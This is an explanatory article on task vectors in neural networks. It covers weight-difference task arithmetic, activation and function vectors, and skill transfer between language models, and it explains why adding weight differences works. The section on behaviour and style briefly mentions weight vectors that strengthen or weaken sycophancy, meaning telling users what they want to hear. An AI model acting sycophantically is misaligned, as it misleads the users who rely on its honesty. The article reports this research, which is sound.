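# Task Vectors: Representing a Task as a Difference in Weights or in Activations

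## What is a task vector, and why do two different things carry the name?

A task vector is a list of numbers that makes a neural network perform a particular task, such as giving the opposite of a word or recognising traffic signs. Researchers use the name for two different objects. The first is a change to the network's weights, the numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. The second is taken from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input, and is inserted back into them while the network processes another input. Both can give a model a task with little computation, and researchers study both as possible evidence of how a model represents a task. But they are produced by different procedures, and in typical language models their sizes differ by a factor of around a million, so a finding about one does not necessarily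 apply to the other.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple non-linear steps in between. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. GPT-J, an open language model used in several task vector experiments, has about 6 billion weights, and the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models has 70 billion. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of data.

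Developers usually train a model in two stages. Pre-training uses a very large, general dataset, and fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller dataset for one task. The model before fine-tuning on that task is called the base model. As long as fine-tuning adds no new parts to the network, each weight in the base model has a counterpart in the fine-tuned model with a somewhat different value, so anyone who has both models can subtract one set of weights from the other.

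Activations exist only while the network is running. The words "big" and "France" produce different activations from the same weights.

### Layers, the residual stream and attention heads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J, 80 in the largest Llama 2). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in terms that later work on activations adopted. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes an update from the stream's current value and adds it to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The stream's value at one layer and one position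 is called a hidden state.

Two sorts of component do the adding. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position on its own, while attention heads move information between positions. For the last position in a prompt, write $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ for the output of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ for the output of head $j$. Then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

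An attention head first computes a query vector from the hidden state at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector from the hidden state at that position and at every earlier one. It then compares the query with each key and turns the scores into proportions that sum to one. Finally it mixes the values in those proportions and multiplies the mixture by an output matrix. In the notation of *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), which leaves out normalisation and positional encoding, the contribution at position $t$ is

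$$a_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} \mathrm{softmax}\big(q_t K^\top / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\big)_i \, v_i\Big) W_O$$

where $q_t$ is the query, $K$ holds the keys, $v_i$ are the values, $d_{\text{head}}$ is the width of the head and $W_O$ is the output matrix. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all.

Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can pause the model partway, add a vector of the same dimension to a hidden state, and run the remaining layers as if an earlier layer had added the vector.

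### In-context learning

Large language models can pick up a task from the prompt alone. Take this one:

hot → cold, wet → dry, up → down, big →

A capable model continues with "small", although the prompt never mentions opposites. This ability is called in-context learning (ICL), and a prompt with some worked examples before the query is a few-shot prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, stressed that the model does this without fine-tuning or any other update to its weights. On CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several.

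In those GPT-3 tests, a "zero-shot" prompt had no examples but still contained an instruction in ordinary language. In work on task vectors, a zero-shot prompt usually contains only the query, here "big →", which gives the model hardly any clue about what to do with the word. So if the model answers "small" only when an experimenter has inserted a vector, the information about the task most likely came from the vector.

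Researchers have not settled how in-context learning works. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists interpretations in terms of Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning, among others.

### The two definitions

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the weight task vector for a task $t$ as

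$$\tau_t = \theta_{\text{ft}}^t - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the vector of all the base model's weights, and $\theta_{\text{ft}}^t$ is the vector of the same weights after fine-tuning on the task. The subtraction is entry by entry. To use the task vector, one multiplies it by a scaling coefficient $\lambda$ and adds the result to the weights $\theta$ of a model with the same architecture, giving $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau_t$. The coefficient is a single number, which Ilharco and colleagues chose using held-out validation data.

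Their experiments covered areas such as image classification, sentiment and toxic text, but the method would be the same for antonyms. You would fine-tune the base model on a large set of pairs like "hot" and "cold", subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, and add the difference to a fresh copy of the base model. The copy should then answer "big →" with "small" without needing examples. With $\lambda = 1$, the arithmetic just rebuilds the fine-tuned model. Weight task vectors became interesting because people can also subtract them, scale them and add several together.

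The activation route involves no training at all. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, ran a model on a few-shot prompt and recorded one hidden state, at the last arrow in the prompt and at an intermediate layer $\ell$:

$$v_t = h_\ell(S, x')$$

$S$ is the set of worked examples, and $x'$ is a stand-in query used so that the vector doesn't depend on the test query. They then ran the model on the test query and its arrow, without examples, and replaced the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with $v_t$. For antonyms, one of their 18 tasks, the later layers complete "big →" with "small" when the method works. This kind of vector is a residual-stream task vector.

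Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, also used antonyms, but built their vector from attention heads. They selected a small set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads for their causal effect on in-context learning (10 of the 448 in GPT-J), averaged each head's output over many prompts for the task, and summed the averages:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^{\,t}$$

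They called the result a function vector (FV) and added it to the hidden state at the last token of a new prompt. Here, "activation task vector" means either a residual-stream task vector or a function vector.

### How one name came to cover both

Ilharco and colleagues coined "task vector" in 2022 for a direction in weight space. They distinguished their vectors, which act on a model's weights, from those of Subramani and colleagues, who had steered language models by adding vectors to their activations (hidden states).

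Hendel and colleagues deliberately gave the term its second meaning in October 2023. In a footnote, they credited it to Ilharco and colleagues, noted that their own vectors live in activation space, and wrote that "we overload the term" because the motivation is similar. In the same month, Todd and colleagues independently reported function vectors. They described the finding of Hendel and colleagues as a "cousin" of theirs and kept the name "task vectors" for the weight version. They also drew a distinction that the shared name hides. Earlier methods, including task arithmetic, create a representation of a task, whereas a function vector is already present in the model and the experimenter only has to extract it.

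The term has since been used more loosely. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) trace it from weights to activations, then to soft prompts, which are learned additions to a model's input. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) distinguish "weight task vectors" from "activation task vectors" in an appendix, but in the main text they group the vectors of Ilharco, Hendel and Todd together as "steering vectors". When a paper uses "task vector" without qualification, readers have to check the method to find out which object the term refers to.

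### Replacing, adding and subtracting

The first kind of task vector is exactly a difference in weights, but "a difference in activations" only loosely describes the second kind, because methods vary in what they extract and how they apply it.

Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, come closest to a literal difference. For each of 256 queries, they record the final hidden state twice, once with task information in the prompt and once with the query alone. They subtract the second state from the first and average the differences. Hendel and colleagues replace the state without subtracting anything. Todd and colleagues add the full mean output of their chosen heads, without subtracting what those heads produce on a prompt with no task. Before arriving at function vectors, they had also tried adding an entire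 mean hidden state without subtraction, and this too induced the task at some layers.

Replacement and addition are nonetheless closely related. Let $h_0$ be the hidden state on "big →" alone and $h_1$ the state recorded from the few-shot prompt. Since

$$h_0 + (h_1 - h_0) = h_1,$$

replacing $h_0$ with $h_1$ has exactly the same effect as adding the difference $h_1 - h_0$. In that sense every patch is the addition of an activation difference.

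But the equivalence holds for only one query at a time. For example, with two-entry vectors, if $h_0 = (1, 2)$ and $h_1 = (4, 0)$, the difference is $(3, -2)$. If another query gives $h_0 = (2, 2)$, replacement still produces $(4, 0)$, but adding the stored difference produces $(5, 0)$. Adding a fixed vector keeps whatever the position already held about the query, while replacement discards it, so later layers have to use attention to fetch the word "big" again from its own position. Kwon and colleagues use the additive form in their analysis, adding a vector $v$ to the zero-shot state, and note that other methods combine the two differently.

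### How large each vector is

A weight task vector has one entry for every parameter of the model, or about 6 billion for GPT-J. An activation task vector has one entry for every dimension of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues report hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and a model of GPT-J's size has a few thousand. At two bytes per number, the weight vector would take up about 12 gigabytes and the activation vector a few kilobytes.

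| | Weight task vector | Activation task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Fine-tuning on the task | Running the model on prompts for the task |
| Entries, for a model like GPT-J | About 6 billion | A few thousand |
| What it alters | The weights, and so the processing of every input | Hidden states, often at one layer and one position |
| How long it lasts | Until someone edits the weights again | Only while someone intervenes in the run |

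The two kinds of vector differ in size partly because they change different parts of the model. Adding a weight task vector can change the computation at every layer. An activation task vector changes only the activations the model computes with, so it can only draw on abilities that the model's weights already support.

The two kinds of task vector save resources in different ways. Ilharco and colleagues note that task arithmetic produces a single model of the original size, which needs no more resources to run than before. Activation task vectors shorten the prompt. Kwon and colleagues note that long sets of examples either add computation at every use or take up memory if the user stores the examples' activations, and a vector that replaces the examples avoids both.

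### Soft prompts, adapters and steering vectors

Three neighbouring techniques are easy to confuse with task vectors.

- A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that training optimises and that the user places in front of the input; Hendel and colleagues see a kinship with their own vectors, but theirs come out of an ordinary run of the model, with no training.
- A low-rank adapter is a pair of thin matrices that developers train while the original weights stay frozen, and whose product they add to a weight matrix. It therefore amounts to a weight difference, but one that has a compact form from the start.
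- A steering vector is any vector that someone adds to activations to change a model's behaviour, often the difference between mean activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. A function vector works in the same way mechanically, but its target is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as word to opposite, where steering usually aims at a trait such as tone or honesty.

### What a working vector would show

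Suppose an experimenter extracts a vector from prompts that pair countries with their capitals, inserts it into the prompt "France →", and gets "Paris". If France did not appear in the original prompts, the vector is very unlikely to have supplied the fact about Paris. That fact was in the model's weights, and the vector somehow caused the model to retrieve it. Todd and colleagues compare the vector to a function reference in programming, which a program can pass around and later use to call the function, even though the reference does not contain the function's code.

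Weight task vectors raise a similar difficulty. The difference between two sets of weights contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including whatever now makes the model do the task. But some of those changes may have nothing to do with the task, and a person may not be able to find the relevant ones among several billion numbers.

Hendel and colleagues listed as a limitation that they do not explain how the model forms or uses the vector, and Todd and colleagues wrote that function vectors are "not yet a complete accounting" of in-context learning. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Dong, Jiang and colleagues still considered it unclear how the vectors emerge and function. An experiment can establish fairly directly that a vector can trigger a task, but it is harder to establish whether the vector also shows how the model does the task.

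## How is a task vector computed from weights, and what can be done with it?

A weight task vector is made by fine-tuning a model once and subtracting its original weights from the fine-tuned ones. People can then use the vector to edit a model without further training. They subtract task vectors to weaken an ability, add several together to give one model several abilities, and combine vectors from related tasks to cover a task for which they have no labelled data. Since 2023, people have also used task vectors to transfer instruction-following and reasoning skills between language models that descend from the same base.

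### From fine-tuning to an edited model

Ilharco and colleagues ran many of their experiments on CLIP, a family of OpenAI image classifiers that match a picture against class names written as text. For each task, they fine-tuned a CLIP model for 2,000 steps at a low learning rate, then subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. Classifiers often get a new final layer for each new set of classes, but CLIP computes its final layer from the class names. They could therefore freeze that layer and train only weights that the original and fine-tuned models share.

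The next step is to choose the scaling coefficient $\lambda$. Adding a single task vector with $\lambda = 1$ just gives back the fine-tuned model, since $\theta_{\text{pre}} + (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) = \theta_{\text{ft}}$. A coefficient between 0 and 1 gives a model on the straight line between the base and fine-tuned models, and a negative coefficient gives one on the same line but on the other side of the base model.

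Ilharco and colleagues tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 or 0.1 and tested each edited model on held-out data. When adding image-classification vectors, they used one coefficient for the whole sum. When subtracting a vector, they used the largest coefficient at which the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on a control task. The search takes little compute because each new coefficient requires an evaluation but no training.

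### A model with two weights

Imagine a model with only two weights, which pre-training has set to $(1.0, 2.0)$. Fine-tuning it to predict the text of Amazon reviews (task A) moves the weights to $(1.4, 2.1)$, and fine-tuning it to predict the text of Yelp reviews (task B) moves them to $(0.9, 2.5)$. The task vectors are

$$\tau_A = (0.4,\ 0.1), \qquad \tau_B = (-0.1,\ 0.5)$$

**Negation** subtracts a vector. With a coefficient of 0.5, removing task A gives $(1.0, 2.0) - 0.5 \times (0.4, 0.1) = (0.8, 1.95)$.

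**Addition** sums the vectors before scaling. The sum is $(0.3, 0.6)$, and with a coefficient of 0.5 the new model is $(1.15, 2.3)$, which is the average of the two fine-tuned models.

**Analogy** estimates a vector for a task that nobody has trained on. Suppose there are Amazon reviews with labels for positive and negative sentiment, and training on them (task C) gives $\tau_C = (0.6, 0.0)$, but the Yelp reviews have no labels. If Amazon text is to Yelp text as Amazon sentiment is to Yelp sentiment (task D), then

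$$\hat{\tau}_D = \tau_C + (\tau_B - \tau_A) = (0.6,\ 0.0) + (-0.5,\ 0.4) = (0.1,\ 0.4)$$

With a coefficient of 1, the model for Yelp sentiment has weights $(1.1, 2.4)$.

This arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the model at $(0.8, 1.95)$ is bad at task A and still good at everything else. We need experiments to find out whether real networks behave that way.

### Negation

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on eight image tasks, including traffic signs, handwritten digits, car models and satellite photographs. They made a separate edited model for each task, and used ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of everyday images, as the control. These are the average accuracies for ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model they used:

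| Model | Target tasks (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the target task | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The loss on ImageNet is small partly because the 95% rule excluded any coefficient that lowered accuracy more. Comparing the task vector with the random vector is a fairer test, since the two had the same magnitude in every layer. Both edits lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, but the random vector lowered accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points, while the task vector lowered it by 45.8. The effect therefore depends on the task vector's direction as well as its size.

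Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make larger errors on the target task, removed the ability almost completely but also ruined the model's other abilities. However, the table makes negation look better against gradient ascent than it should. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues moved only part of the way from the base model towards the gradient-ascent model, and this gave a better trade-off between forgetting and control accuracy than negation did. Negation still has the practical advantage that it works with an ordinary fine-tuned model, which someone may already have published.

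Ilharco and colleagues' word "forgetting" may also be too strong. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, but a model that could no longer tell the ten digits apart would still get about 10% right. The edited model scored well below that, so it must still be responding to which digit it sees.

The effect varied a lot between tasks. Accuracy on SUN397, a dataset of scene photographs, fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Negation tended to work best where fine-tuning had improved the model most, and Ilharco and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to remove a behaviour that the base model already shows strongly. This limits the use of negation for removing unwanted behaviour, which may well already be strong in the base model.

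They also used negation to make GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, less toxic. They fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights, and had each model write 1,000 texts from a provocative opening. An automatic classifier rated 4.8% of the original model's texts as toxic, compared with 0.8% of the edited model's. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic texts and a perplexity of 17.2. Using a random vector changed neither measure.

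The result was much weaker in GPT-2 Small. The share of toxic texts fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, compared with 3.2% with a random vector. The difference between the two vectors, seven texts in a thousand, could easily be due to chance.

### Addition

To compare tasks of different difficulty, Ilharco and colleagues report normalised accuracy:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the edited model}}{\text{accuracy of the model fine-tuned on that task}}$$

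The fine-tuned ViT-L/14 scores 99.3% on traffic signs but 82.4% on SUN397 scenes. An edited model with 80% on both would therefore have a normalised accuracy of 0.81 on traffic signs and 0.97 on SUN397. Using a separate fine-tuned model for each task always gives a normalised accuracy of 1.

Adding the vectors of two image tasks produced a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy. With all eight vectors available, the best model reached 91.2%, while a single model trained on all eight datasets together reached 99.4%. Addition therefore loses some accuracy, and the loss grows with the number of tasks. However, it doesn't require collecting the datasets in one place or training again when a ninth task is added.

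When adding task vectors together, multiplying each by a coefficient between 0.3 and 0.5 was often close to the best choice. The best combination often left out some vectors. Changing the random seed for fine-tuning made little difference, but high learning rates hurt the combined model more than the individual models.

Ilharco and colleagues also added vectors from models that other people had trained. They downloaded six fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google text model, from the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository. The versions were trained for tasks as different as summarising news and classifying film reviews, yet models built from pairs of their vectors kept 96.7% of the fine-tuned versions' performance. Adding downloaded vectors to improve a model on its own task helped much less. For each of four language tasks, they searched 427 downloaded models for the most helpful vector, and the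 average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

### Analogy

Ilharco and colleagues tested the sentiment example above in both directions on three sizes of T5. They compared the model produced by the analogy with one fine-tuned only on the other site's labelled reviews and one fine-tuned on the target site's. They used one coefficient for the sentiment vector and another for the two text vectors, because giving more weight to sentiment worked better.

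With Amazon as the target, the middle-sized T5 scored 90.8% after training on Yelp labels, 93.2% after training on Amazon labels, and 92.7% with the analogy. The analogy gave most of the benefit of training on Amazon labels without using any, but this was the largest improvement of the six. The smallest was 0.1 points, for the largest T5 on Yelp. That model had little room to improve because it already scored 95.0% without the analogy.

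Analogies helped more when the missing data was a kind of image. For example, Ilharco and colleagues estimated a vector for sketches of lions from the vectors for sketches of dogs, photographs of lions and photographs of dogs. Accuracy on the missing kind of image rose by 3.4 percentage points on average, about as much as labelling a hundred images would have added.

Their most striking analogy result is also the hardest to interpret. They estimated a vector for pictures of kings from vectors for queens, men and women, and ViT-L/14's accuracy on kings rose from 0% to 100%. But CLIP could already recognize kings, so to simulate a new concept they had labelled every category "something" during training. They tested the edited model on pictures of kings and on ImageNet. A model that labelled every picture of a person "something" could also have done well on both tests.

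### Moving skills between language models

With current language models, people mostly add a difference to a model that has already had other training. A company may have trained a base model further on its own documents, for example, and want it to follow instructions too. If someone has published an instruction-tuned version of the same base, the company can try

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

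Here a coefficient of 1 no longer returns an existing model, because the starting weights are different.

*Chat Vector* (2023) applied this formula to a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had been further pre-trained on text in another language. It subtracted the weights of Llama 2 from those of Llama 2-chat and added the difference to this model. The resulting model could follow instructions in the new language.

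Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, tested whether the target model keeps what it has learned after the addition. They trained Llama 3.1 further on a document from a field that was new to it, added an instruction-tuning difference, and asked 60 questions about the document. The edited models answered 76.7% correctly and the ordinary instruction-tuned models answered none correctly, so much of the knowledge survived. The researchers did not test the further-trained model on these questions before the addition, so we can't tell how much was lost.

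General skills carried over less evenly. The version with 8 billion weights scored 56.5 on a test of tool use, against 67.9 for the official instruction-tuned model, and 60.4 against 69.5 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The losses were smaller at 70 billion weights. Cao and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how they did the further pre-training, so the vector may not have caused all of the loss.

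#### Reasoning

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They took two published versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, that people had trained on the same school maths problems. One had learned by imitating worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and the other through a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. Their vector is

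$$v = \theta_{\text{GRPO}} - \theta_{\text{SFT}} = (\theta_{\text{GRPO}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}) - (\theta_{\text{SFT}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The vector is one weight task vector minus another, and the subtraction is meant to cancel whatever both versions learned from the maths problems. The vector was added to the official instruction-tuned Qwen2.5.

The paper's headline result is a 4.9-point gain on the maths benchmark GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-weight model, but part of that gain comes from the prompt. Adding the vector alone raised accuracy from 45.1% to 47.7%. Accuracy reached 50.0% only when the prompt also told the model to think step by step, an instruction the unedited model did not get. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy to 33.4%, which is better evidence that the vector affects something the model uses for maths. On SciQ, a set of science questions, adding the vector alone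 lowered the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy from 39.6% to 38.1%.

All these figures come from single runs, and some baselines look low. Zbeeb and colleagues measured 76.8% on HumanEval for the unedited 7-billion-weight model, while the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 84.8%. Even with the vector and the extra instruction, their model reached only 80.5%. The two teams may have used different prompts and settings, and a vector can look useful when it only restores performance that the test conditions had lowered. Zbeeb and colleagues also noticed that the edited model formatted its answers more consistently, which can raise a benchmark score without improving reasoning.

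In *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025), Oguchi, Wei and colleagues added a reasoning vector to a version of Qwen2.5 tuned for Japanese. The model solved 10 of 30 competition maths problems in Japanese, up from 4, and 16 in English, up from 7. The gain is large for an edit without training, but the test was small and they ran it only once. They also counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Models trained to reason at length tend to write many numbers, so this rule may have favoured the edited model.

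The most thorough of these tests is by Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowledge is Not Enough*. They wanted to teach Qwen2.5-7B new facts and have it use them well, without repeating compute-intensive reinforcement learning for each new set of documents. They fine-tuned the model on one set, then trained it with reinforcement learning, and subtracted the fine-tuned weights from the final weights to get a "skill vector". For new documents, they fine-tuned the model on the text and added the vector instead of repeating the reinforcement learning.

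When the model had to answer questions about a passage it had been trained on but could no longer see, the vector raised accuracy from 39.7% to 56.9%. The benefit shrank when the model had to learn many passages at once. With 2,067 passages, the vector raised accuracy from 43.4% to 49.2%, and training on better material written by GPT-4.1 matched that accuracy without the vector. For tool use, Tang and colleagues computed the vector from film-related tools only, and it raised the average success rate across 20 other categories from 21.9% to 32.2%.

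They also compared the vector with the training it was meant to replace. On ten long documents, fine-tuning alone gave 32.9% and fine-tuning plus the vector gave 44.6%. Reinforcement learning on each document reached 46.2%, but took 91 minutes per document on eight GPUs. Adding the vector before the fine-tuning rather than after gave only 36.5%, perhaps because the later training disturbed it. All of these experiments used one model family at one size.

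A coefficient of 1 usually works well in these papers. Tang and colleagues used it throughout, and Zbeeb and colleagues found it better than 0.5 or 1.5. Cao and colleagues took a weight difference from Llama 3, added it to Llama 3.1, and varied the coefficient between 0.5 and 1.5. Performance changed little and mostly peaked near 1. Ilharco and colleagues needed lower values when they added several vectors together.

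#### Behaviour and style

Other researchers make vectors for how a model responds. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, the vector comes from two small fine-tuning runs, one encouraging a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and the other encouraging its opposite. Subtracting one weight change from the other should cancel what the runs share, such as the subject matter of the training examples. The resulting vector can strengthen or weaken the behaviour, and its effects often generalised further than those of activation steering. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues similarly subtract the weights of models trained on contrasting writing styles, and use the coefficient to set the style's strength.

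A task vector can also add new knowledge to an instruction-tuned model. *GIFT* (2026) describes an earlier method, Shadow-FT, that trains the base model on a new task and adds the resulting change in weights to the instruction-tuned model, because training that model directly can be unstable. GIFT also trains the base model, but it uses the instruction-tuned model's confidence in each token to set how much that token counts in training, so that the change fits the instruction-tuned model better.

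### What the models must have in common

All the models must have the same architecture, including the number of layers and the shapes of the weight matrices. For language models, Zbeeb and colleagues add that the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, must also match. Otherwise, a row of the table that turns tokens into vectors could represent different words in different models. The method also requires access to the weights, so it can't be used on models that a company offers only as an online service.

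The plain method needs models with a common origin as well as matching shapes. If two networks started from different random weights, the same position in a matrix may serve a different purpose in each, and then the sum has no clear meaning. Ilharco and colleagues combined only models that came from the same pre-trained weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes this common origin as an implicit assumption of the method, and *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes that this requirement limits all the tasks to one base model. Zbeeb and colleagues leave open whether a reasoning vector could move from a Llama model to a Qwen model.

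The restriction still leaves many models to choose from, because a few base models have been fine-tuned very many times. In 2022, the Hugging Face Hub already had more than 3,000 models fine-tuned from the same version of BERT, a text model from Google. But a suitable set can still be hard to find. Oguchi and colleagues chose their three Qwen models because they could find no other set with a base model, a reasoning model and a Japanese model of the same architecture.

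A task vector can also be added to a model that has moved quite far from the common base. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) added the instruction-tuning difference of Qwen2.5-7B to Dream-7B. Dream began from Qwen's weights, but further training turned it into a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words across a text instead of always predicting the next one. The paper reports that such transfers were broadly effective.

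## Why does adding and subtracting weight differences work, and when does it fail?

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so adding two weight changes is not guaranteed to add their effects. Yet Ilharco and colleagues added eight task vectors to one CLIP model and kept most of the accuracy of the eight specialist models. Researchers have tried to explain why interference, the drop in performance on one task from adding another task's vector, often stays small. Their explanations involve the angles between the vectors, the inputs each vector affects, how fine-tuning produces the vectors, and how the tasks relate to each other. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that the field has no established formal definition of interference, and some of the working measures conflict.

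### Nearly perpendicular vectors

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(\tau_A, \tau_B) = \frac{\tau_A \cdot \tau_B}{\lVert\tau_A\rVert\,\lVert\tau_B\rVert}$$

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Task vectors for different tasks typically have cosines close to zero, according to *DivMerge* (2025), which compares vectors for seven language-understanding tasks and four text-generation tasks. The simplest explanation of task arithmetic builds on this observation. If two vectors are perpendicular, adding one does not move the model along the other, so it may not affect the other task.

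This argument leaves out the model's inputs, as the two-weight model from the previous section shows. Its task vectors were $\tau_A = (0.4, 0.1)$ and $\tau_B = (-0.1, 0.5)$, which have a cosine of only 0.05. Suppose the model multiplies two input numbers by its two weights and adds the results. On the input $(1, 1)$, $\tau_A$ raises the output by 0.5 and $\tau_B$ raises it by 0.4, so if this input belongs to task A, task B's vector disturbs the output almost as much as task A's own vector changes it. On the input $(5, 1)$, $\tau_A$ raises the output by 2.1 and $\tau_B$ has no effect. The cosine is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the input. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows formally that ordinary orthogonality is the right condition only when a task's inputs vary equally in every direction.

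A cosine near zero may also tell us little about the tasks, because two random vectors with a billion entries typically have a cosine of around 0.00003. In *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on the same task in several languages and expected similar vectors, but the cosines were fairly low even for related languages such as English and German.

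High cosines may still be a warning sign. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Xiong and colleagues, who raised the cosines between task vectors while keeping each model's performance on its own task fixed, and found that the merged model collapsed. But under the measure used in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), perpendicular task vectors, which look safe if high cosines are the warning sign, interfere more than identical ones. This measure treats interference as the variance between the task vectors at each weight. For two vectors of length 1, the variances add up to 0 if the vectors are identical, 0.5 if perpendicular and 1 if opposite.

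### Separate effects on separate inputs

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, moved the question from the vectors to the model's outputs. Let $f(x; \theta)$ be the output for input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and let $\mathcal{D}_t$ be the set of inputs that belong to task $t$, with no overlap between tasks. A model has weight disentanglement for a set of task vectors if

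$$f\Big(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_t \lambda_t \tau_t\Big) = \begin{cases} f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda_t \tau_t) & \text{if } x \in \mathcal{D}_t \\ f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}}) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to none of the tasks} \end{cases}$$

If someone adds the vectors for traffic signs and handwritten digits to the base model, the edited model should process a traffic sign as if only the traffic-sign vector had been added, and a photograph of a dog exactly as the base model does.

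This condition nearly restates what people want from task arithmetic, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues show that it is equivalent to their formal version of task arithmetic. The condition doesn't require the model to be accurate, since a task vector could affect only its own task and still leave the model giving wrong answers. It also assumes that each input belongs to one task, which suits image datasets better than language, where the same review might need a summary or a sentiment label.

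The definition's main advantage is that researchers can measure how far a model departs from it. For two tasks, the disentanglement error is

$$\xi(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = \sum_{t=1}^{2} \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_t}\big[\text{the class predicted with } \lambda_t\tau_t \text{ alone} \neq \text{the class predicted with both vectors}\big]$$

In the CLIP model ViT-B/32, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the error was small near the base model and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the earlier finding that sums of task vectors work best with coefficients well below 1. The error is zero by definition when both coefficients are zero, so every model has some region of low error around its starting point, and the informative measurement is how far that region extends.

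### The tangent-space approximation

One candidate explanation for disentanglement is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly. Any smooth function looks straight over a short enough distance. For a network, the first-order approximation is

$$f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}} + \tau) \approx f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}}) + \tau \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\ \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

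The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. The right-hand side is linear in $\tau$ but can be a complicated function of the input $x$. Researchers call the set of functions it can produce the tangent space of the base model.

In this linear approximation, the effects of two vectors add exactly, but in a real network they may also interact. For example, if an output equals $w_1 w_2$ and both weights are 1, raising either weight by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5, but raising both raises it by 1.25. The extra 0.25 comes from the interaction, which the approximation leaves out. Even a small interaction can matter. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) traces the harm in merged models to the direction of a small residual term in each layer, and argues that measuring the term's size misses the problem.

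Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether CLIP operates in this linear regime. They first applied ordinary task vectors to the linear approximation of the base model. They then fine-tuned the linear approximation itself, so that training could find vectors suited to it. The table gives average accuracies over the eight image tasks that Ilharco and colleagues used. Higher is better for addition, and lower is better for negation, which is subject to the same 95% rule for ImageNet as before.

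| Method | ViT-B/32, addition (%) | ViT-B/32, negation (%) | ViT-L/14, addition (%) | ViT-L/14, negation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
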